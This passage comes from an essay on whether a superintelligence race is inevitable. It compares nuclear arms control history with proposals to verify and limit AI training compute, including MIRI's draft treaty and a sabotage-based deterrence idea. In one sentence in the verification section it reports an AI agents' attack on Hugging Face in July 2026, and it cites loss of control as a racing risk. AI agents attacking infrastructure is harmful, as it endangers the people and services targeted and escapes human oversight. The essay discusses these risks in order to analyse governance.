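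The Americans didn't know this at the time. In 1944 they ran an intelligence operation called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got, as The New York Review of Books describes. By the end of that year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the laboratory at Los Alamos only to deter Hitler, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear the Germans would fail.

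*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat heard from colleagues who stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. It was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, according to CERN Courier, so from then on the project had no competitor in the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already told Rotblat in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

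By the time the Americans learned that Germany wasn't racing to build a bomb, their own was half-finished and they had new reasons to complete it. Their success led Stalin to commit fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, which gave them a real competitor. Similarly, the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles between 1957 and 1962, believing that it was behind, although the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a large build-up.

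Neither case shows that the Americans should have ignored the danger. If they had waited in 1941 for proof of a German bomb, the proof might have come too late. But early intelligence about a rival is very valuable, and a government that starts a race out of fear should decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

### The plan of 1946

In March 1946 a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could use the same uranium and many of the same plants for electricity or for bombs. They wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run power stations with fuel from the Authority. The consultants wrongly believed that nobody could turn this fuel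 into a weapon. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it substantially. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan five days after Baruch's speech.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
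|---|---|---|---|
| **Main safeguard** | The Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns dangerous plants, and private companies mine and refine | States promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| **Order of steps** | The United States hands over plants and bombs in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes first, and American bombs go last | States destroy all bombs within three months |
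| **Response to cheating** | Openness and a balance of plants between countries | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Baruch argued most about the veto, although it was the least important issue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that if a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have gone to war regardless of the Security Council's rules.

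The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Because only the United States had bombs in 1946, almost any sequence would have left one side exposed, unlike in a simple model of a race, where both sides can stop at the same moment.

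Inspectors thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have learned where to bomb Soviet plants. Stalin had some reason to fear such an attack, because several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war.

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten countries supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Neither superpower paused its programme during the talks, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

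Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to protect Europe from the Soviet army, and most expected their monopoly to last for years. Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, but that it might have succeeded if Stalin had died in 1945 or the balance of power had been more equal.

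This is the strongest historical evidence for the claim that no agreement can stop a race between great powers. But it is only one case, and it began in unusually bad conditions, with one side holding a monopoly on the bomb and the other led by Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more hopeful lesson that governments may adopt proposals that would normally seem naive when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has just failed. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially proposed to give it up, even if many of its officials didn't mean it.

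### Kennedy's forecast

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). By 1975 there were seven at most. China had joined the first four, India had exploded a device, and Israel almost certainly had weapons that it didn't acknowledge. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, making nine today.

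Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he gave the figures for 1970 and 1975 as what might happen "unless we are successful", not as inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban can't explain much of the difference by itself, because it allowed underground tests and a country can build a simple uranium bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

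Roughly thirty countries have at least explored building a nuclear bomb, and ten have built one. Counts of the first group vary because historians disagree about how much research amounts to a programme. Those that stopped before building one include Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

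South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government started the programme in the 1970s, when it was isolated abroad because of apartheid and feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola. By 1989 it had six uranium bombs. That year F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to dismantle them. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Many observers suspect that his government also didn't want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, after the bombs were gone. International inspectors then checked his account. No foreign power forced him to disarm, but he acted only when the threat that had justified the bombs was disappearing.

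Taiwan still faced a threat from China when it gave up its nuclear weapons program. It began working towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964 and bought a research reactor from Canada that could make plutonium. In the 1970s the United States, which supplied Taiwan's arms and the fuel for its power stations, discovered the work and made the government promise to end it, but the work continued in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and the Americans then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan had one of the strongest motives in the world for having a bomb, but it gave up because it couldn't risk losing American protection.

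### Why most countries stopped

Taiwan's case supports two explanations for restraint, protection and coercion, and both have exceptions. South Korea, Japan and West Germany have relied on American protection instead of building bombs, but Britain and France built them despite having that protection. Coercion works best against a country that depends on whoever is applying it. North Korea, which had little trade to lose, built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its effort to secret uranium plants. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war and years of inspections.

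The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire a bomb, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing, and one that does can refuse, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or leave, as North Korea announced in 2003. But inspections can help where countries would want a bomb only if their neighbours had one. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, and neither has built a bomb.

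Domestic politics mattered too. Sweden had the reactors and engineers to build a bomb, and its military wanted one, but the governing Social Democrats were divided and a public campaign opposed it. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Difficulty and expense don't seem to be the main reason so few countries built nuclear bombs. They were major obstacles in the 1940s, when separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. But Ord notes that small teams made centrifuges work after the war, and that these were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The improvements were minor and used techniques that engineers already had. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, many more countries should have built bombs as the work got easier. Bostrom's point that neglected technologies become easier over time therefore holds for the bomb, but the number of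 countries that own it stayed far below Kennedy's figures.

No single cause accounts for all the countries that stopped their nuclear weapons programs. Supporters of restraint therefore have several kinds of pressure that can work, and one may succeed where another fails, but no known method works on every country.

### The arms race and the treaties

The superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. In 1953, Oppenheimer wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. Both countries kept building for another three decades. The Federation of American Scientists puts the world's peak at about 70,000 warheads, in 1986.

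*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear weapons in January 2026, down more than 80% from the peak. Treaties account for part of the fall. The superpowers first limited their missiles in the SALT agreements of the 1970s. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that these agreements did little to reduce arsenals but prepared the way for later treaties that did. By the 1970s the two sides were roughly equal, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite without sending inspectors. Neither had been true in 1946. The deepest cuts came only when the Cold War was ending, so the treaties may have followed better relations as much as they caused them.

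Recent trends are worse, with about 9,745 warheads now in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total number of warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. According to SIPRI, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in a year, according to Start Magazine's *Nuclear race how China, Russia and the USA are leading rearmament*, although the United States and Russia still hold about 83% of the world's stockpile.

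The treaties have weakened as well. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 after the one extension it allowed, leaving the two largest arsenals without any treaty limit. The comprehensive test ban, which countries began signing in 1996, has never come into force because the United States and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025.

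Iran is the hardest current case for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is a member and denies wanting a bomb, but by 2025 it had enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations need and close to weapons grade. In June of that year Israel, which has never joined the treaty, bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States followed. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Other governments could conclude that approaching a bomb is dangerous, or that it is safer to have one already, as North Korea does. If enough of them draw the second conclusion, nuclear weapons may still spread as widely as Kennedy forecast, though later than he expected.

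### Great powers and luck

All the countries that gave up the bomb were weaker than the United States or the Soviet Union, and many depended on one of them. No agreement has kept the bomb from a great power that was determined to have it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each built one, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised all four as nuclear powers along with the United States. West Germany comes closest to an exception. It promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and later discussed a joint project with France and Italy that came to nothing. But Germany was divided, and West Germany relied on American troops. This history is therefore better evidence of how great powers can restrain other countries than of how they can restrain each other, which is what an agreement between the United States and China would require.

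Some people also doubt that the record counts as a success, because the world may have been lucky. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and by most accounts a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, which almost nobody would knowingly accept, the chance of avoiding one until now would still have been about 44%. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war therefore don't show that the risk was low.

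Luck explains the absence of nuclear war better than it explains the small number of nuclear powers. A single mistake can start a war overnight, whereas about twenty governments took years to decide against nuclear weapons. Their decisions probably also made avoiding war less dependent on luck, since 25 nuclear powers would have had more crises and more warning systems that could fail.

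## Where superintelligence is like a nuclear weapon and where it is not

Nuclear history is a guide to superintelligence only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that made restraint possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works generally point to the same similarities: both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also list many differences, which critics often treat as reasons to drop the comparison. But only some of these differences make superintelligence harder to stop than nuclear weapons, and others make it easier.

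| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Superintelligence | Effect on the case for inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce inputs** | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers | Weakens it, as long as training needs that many chips |
| **Visible facilities** | Reactors are easy to see, but governments can hide centrifuge plants | Large data centres are easy to see, but their computations are not | Weakens it for large projects |
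| **Copying** | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the trained model can copy it | Strengthens it once a first model exists |
| **Civilian value** | Electricity and medicine, mostly from material unfit for bombs | The same chips and methods earn money across the economy | Strengthens it |
| **Builders** | Governments | Companies that governments can regulate | Weakens it, if those governments want a halt |
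| **Possession without use** | Deters attack | Brings little until the owner runs the system | Strengthens it |
| **Accidents** | Mostly harm people nearby | Could harm everyone, including the builder | Weakens it, if leaders believe in the danger |

### Copies, profits and accidents

A government that steals the design of a bomb still has to make the uranium or plutonium. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Companies also release models to the public. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, approvingly quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear world has nothing like "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Copying makes superintelligence very hard to contain once somebody has built it, but it doesn't help anyone build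 the first one.

Countries could give up the bomb without giving up nuclear electricity, partly because the two need different fuel. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Nobody has found a similar dividing line between commercial AI and AI that could lead to superintelligence. A model that writes software for paying customers can also write software for training its successor. Halting the development of more capable models would therefore cost businesses more than nuclear restraint did, at least if those models would be as profitable as investors expect.

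Governments built every nuclear weapon, and nobody had the authority to order the Soviet government to stop. Companies are building advanced AI, and the American and Chinese governments can give companies orders. Until they do, a few executives make the decisions. Gibbons compares these executives to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The head of an AI company can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but can release a model that other people later use to do enormous harm. She thinks the analogy is helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

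Nuclear weapons also differ from superintelligence in that they benefit their owner without being used. A country can keep a bomb in a bunker for fifty years and deter its enemies the whole time, because they know it is there. Beyond a certain number, extra bombs add little, so the superpowers could eventually agree on limits without leaving themselves defenceless. The owner of a superintelligence would benefit mainly by running it to design products, weapons and better AI. It is hard to say how much of that work would be enough, which makes a limit harder to negotiate.

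Accidents are the best reason to expect more restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing. Two of them, defeat by a rival and war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, loss of control, is new, since the Soviet Union never had to worry that its own missiles would take over the country. As in the game-theory models, a large enough danger of losing control would give a government its own reason to stop.

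This only works on leaders who believe in the danger, and no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has happened to convince them. Several works in Hatz's review make this point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a terrorist attack carried out with AI, a near miss or a clear experimental result might change governments' minds. It points out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed the industry but has not yet had anything like that effect.

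### Uranium and chips

Uranium ore is fairly common but hard to enrich. Silicon, the raw material of chips, is even more common, but it is hard to turn into processors fast enough to train a frontier model. Very few companies can do this. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to produce most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

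A supply chain like this is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control an input that governments can monitor or withhold it. They can withhold it to coerce a rival, as the United States does by restricting chip sales to China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very good security preserved the American lead. Governments can also keep a register of every chip, so that the parties to an agreement know who has how many. Huawei is leading China's effort to develop its own chips, and each success makes coercion less effective. A register would still work if China let inspectors into its factories.

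Chips are in some ways harder to find than uranium. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and detect a few particles of enriched uranium long after somebody has moved the rest. As Hatz notes, chips give off no radiation. But chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, which makes a large data centre hard to hide, though many smaller ones would be easier to hide.

Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Suppose the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors registered 99% of them. The missing 100,000 could still train a very large model. The number of missing chips therefore matters more than their share of the total, and registering new chips wouldn't remove the risk from old, unregistered ones. The best gaming graphics processors are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement would have to cover them, limit their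 AI functions or accept the risk of leaving them out.

### What inspectors could check

The race argument's third premise is that nobody could check or enforce an agreement to stop. The most thorough study of checking is by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately assume that the job will be hard. In their scenario, companies can train large models across many small data centres, training methods improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty would have to cover. They judge several kinds of agreement, including these:

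| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A halt to superintelligence would depend mostly on rules about computing in data centres. The main difficulty is the one that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control: thorough inspections reveal secrets, in this case a company's methods and perhaps its customers' military plans. Harack and colleagues describe a way round the problem:

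1. As a data centre works, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of code and data. This is a short string calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later sees them can confirm that they are the same.
2. The owner sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built, inspected and secured together.
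3. Computers there check the material against the commitments, so the owner can't substitute something harmless.
4. They then run the other country's tests and report only whether the owner kept to the rules.

The trusted hardware could be inside the AI chips. Some leading chips already have the necessary security features, but adding new features would take years, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The alternative is to attach separate devices to the network cables between chips. These could use older, simpler technology that both sides know how to inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install them with as little as several months of concentrated work, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing so on a large scale are unknown.

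Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, propose six separate layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features in chips, taps on networks, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer could catch some of what the others miss. Power meters, for example, let inspectors compare a data centre's electricity use with the work its owner has declared. If the electricity use implies that the chips did a million units of work, and the owner has declared only 600,000, inspectors can ask about the rest.

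Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, so states could start with them. But how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems, such as how to tell from network traffic exactly what a group of chips has been doing. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so the verification it describes would miss smaller ones.

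Even perfect inspectors could confirm only that a company had obeyed a rule, not whether the rule made anyone safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would ideally let a project proceed only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments, so the paper substitutes the amount of computation used in training, which is much easier to count but measures danger only indirectly.

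So the third premise is right about 2026, because no country can now verify what another's data centres are computing, but it looks wrong as a claim about what is possible. Harack and colleagues may be too optimistic, since most of their system exists only on paper and intelligence agencies would try hard to defeat it. But they identify no part of it that breaks a law of physics or needs a great scientific discovery. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, repeats that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets. Those tools still need a government willing to pay for them before it has anything to verify.

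### An agency like the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need a similar body, and the idea has been popular since. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's methods one by one to see what AI inspectors could learn from them.

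Most of the scholars in Hatz's review doubt that anyone could simply copy the agency. It has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software spreads easily and changes quickly, perhaps faster than an international body could revise its procedures. Many scholars would rather combine features of several institutions. One proposal, Chips for Peace, borrows from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that didn't join. Critics object that arrangements like this would divide the world into countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons.

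The International Atomic Energy Agency's main job is to check that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them, and it doesn't count American or Russian warheads. But an equivalent agency for AI would have to restrain the strongest countries.

The better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles had made such a treaty possible. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty provided enough verification. However, missiles are easier to count than computations, and each side still had thousands of other nuclear weapons to fall back on if the other cheated.

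### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the most detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of an agreement that governments could adopt.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. Members would limit the number of arithmetical operations that anyone could use to train a model:

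- Above 10²⁴ operations, they would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work.
- Below 10²², nobody would need permission.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, required. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research into better training methods. It would first use diplomacy and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could then disrupt their projects by other means.

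Scher and colleagues want all countries included because leaving any out would limit the delay. They estimate, much as ChinaTalk does, that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, so a pause by the United States alone would gain at most six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years. These estimates support the claim about unilateral pauses, but they also suggest that almost all of the difficulty is in getting the two governments to agree, since together they could put great pressure on everyone else.

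The ban on research is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make it practical to interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and gather intelligence on them. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the agreement allows. But research can be done without a large building or much electricity, so a small group that worked on paper and tested its ideas on a few chips might escape notice for years.

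Scher and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their plan. It leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a government that openly broke the agreement could start a huge training run immediately. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a government that cheated might need ten years or more to rebuild them, but the world would also lose the ordinary benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because they thought governments were more likely to accept it. They concede that no government is ready to accept even that, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

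The draft avoids the main problem of 1946, when only one side had anything to give up. Both countries now have frontier companies and could stop at the same time. China might still object that American companies would keep running the better models they had already trained. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and his RAND colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a proposal can't look fair to a rival if it makes one country's lead permanent.

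### Limits that have to keep falling

Physics sets a rough minimum for how much uranium a bomb needs. Better designs have reduced the amount somewhat, but nobody will ever make a bomb from a gram, so inspectors can use much the same limits for decades. The computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling fast as researchers find better methods and data, and it has no known minimum of this kind.

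If a model now takes C operations to train, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years an equally capable model takes

C / rᵗ.

Suppose a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ operations. To keep blocking the same capability, the cap would have to fall as follows:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cap after two years | Cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
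| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study's margin of error ran from about 1.8-fold to more than fivefold a year. Estimates from late 2025 vary even more widely, and one is about sixfold. The disagreement matters because the effect compounds, so doubling the yearly factor makes the cap after five years 32 times lower.

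Averages can also hide sudden jumps. According to the same 2024 study, the invention of the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of another such jump.

MIRI's limits would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically gets perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. If methods improved threefold a year for two years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than seven months. After a little over four years of such improvement, the model would need only 10²² operations, few enough that its developer wouldn't have to tell anybody. Scher and colleagues want to ban research for this reason. Without the ban, they say,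 inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which they think would be wrong even if it were possible.

A treaty might slow this erosion even if some research continued in secret. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and they couldn't do that with 16 chips. But Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI research, because existing models could then find ways round the hardware limits. Amodei says this automation is already starting, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to restrict how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

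A fixed cap on computation would therefore become useless well within ten years. This does not mean that 16 chips could train a superintelligence in a few years, because no model that companies can train today is one. To delay superintelligence for more than ten years, states would also have to restrain research, which nobody has tried to do across a whole commercial field.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

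States might also stop each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, later of Meta. The paper adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. In the paper's version, mutual assured AI malfunction, no state dares to try to dominate through AI because its rivals would sabotage the project.

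A rival would start with spying and then secretly interfere with training. If that failed, it could attack the data centres' power supply or computers, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are already vulnerable enough for this kind of deterrence to work. To make it more stable, they want states to say clearly which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres away from cities.

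If they are right, the third premise of the race argument fails in a different way, because states could prevent superintelligence without trusting each other. But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised serious objections, including that nobody has defined the red line. Companies improve their models every few months, and it is unclear which improvement would count as a bid for dominance. Progress is also hard for outsiders to see. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An attack on a major data centre could also escalate into a war between nuclear powers.

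Timing is another difference from the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, a government that was unsure what its enemy was doing could safely wait, because its missiles would survive an attack and it could retaliate. A government that relied on sabotage to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to act before the rival succeeded, so waiting would be dangerous if it thought success was close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't convincingly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others.

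Some of this fear may be exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that a superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the rival's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. If he is right, a nuclear power could survive coming second and would have less reason to race or to bomb a rival. But a government that mistakenly believed its deterrent was about to fail could still strike first in a crisis.

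Harack and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a country known to be close to an unbeatable surprise weapon might have reason to renounce it, if it could find a way, so that a desperate enemy wouldn't attack first. With AI, the difficulty is proving the renunciation. Inspections would help even without a treaty banning anything, because a government that could show it had stopped would no longer be a target. They would also give rivals better evidence than spies can, which would make attacks on harmless projects less likely. Deterrence would therefore be safer if states used it together with verification rather than instead of it.

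### Whether an imperfect analogy can teach anything

Gibbons worries that nuclear comparisons are steering American policy off course, and she objects in particular to the image of a new Manhattan Project. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons would rather give the government more time and room to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. The image is also misleading because superintelligence has no agreed definition. The Manhattan Project had a definite product, and everyone could tell when it worked, but a government that organised a project to win the race to superintelligence couldn't be sure when it had won.

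Others think policymakers have picked the wrong nuclear precedent. Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND compare the Baruch Plan, which failed, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which largely succeeded. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. This is a strong reason to doubt that a treaty will come soon, but a weaker reason to think that one can never come, and the United States and China have at least begun to talk. But governments took more than twenty years after Hiroshima to reach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they may not have that long to agree on superintelligence.

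The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied a more modest kind of cooperation, in which the United States sometimes helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. He found that complicated safety technology was harder to share because engineers couldn't explain it without revealing sensitive information, so the two sides needed more trust. AI safety methods are likely to have the same problem when they are hard to separate from methods for making models more capable.

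Hatz defends the analogy against its critics, arguing that comparisons can be useful even when two technologies are very different. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability. Governments can learn from it which approaches failed, and it is also useful to find that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. The analogy also makes it easier to discuss proposals as bold as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

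Hatz is right about all of these uses, but none of them is a forecast. A single case can suggest a warning or an idea for a treaty, but estimating how likely states are to stop superintelligence would require many similar cases, and the atomic bomb is only one. People who cite it to show that superintelligence is or isn't inevitable claim more for the comparison than Hatz does. She also notes that as AI has advanced, researchers have shifted their preferred precedents from the first years of the bomb to later treaties and regulation, and that the most relevant precedent may change faster than they can study it. Many of the differences that critics stress are features AI shares with the internet, including private ownership, software that anyone can copy, and uses in every part of the economy.

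## The comparison with the internet

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a hearing on AI by urging Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet". Sam Altman, testifying for OpenAI, said that what happened with the internet needed to happen again, according to the record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). People use the internet's history to support three arguments about AI:

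- Governments couldn't control the internet, so they can't control AI.
- The internet flourished because governments left it alone, so they should leave AI alone.
- The internet was bound to come and so is AI, so resisting it is futile.

Cruz wants the government to leave AI alone and also treats its arrival as inevitable. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said in the autumn of 2025 that "AI is coming whether you like it or not" and that the question was which nation would win the race.

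### Jell-O on the wall

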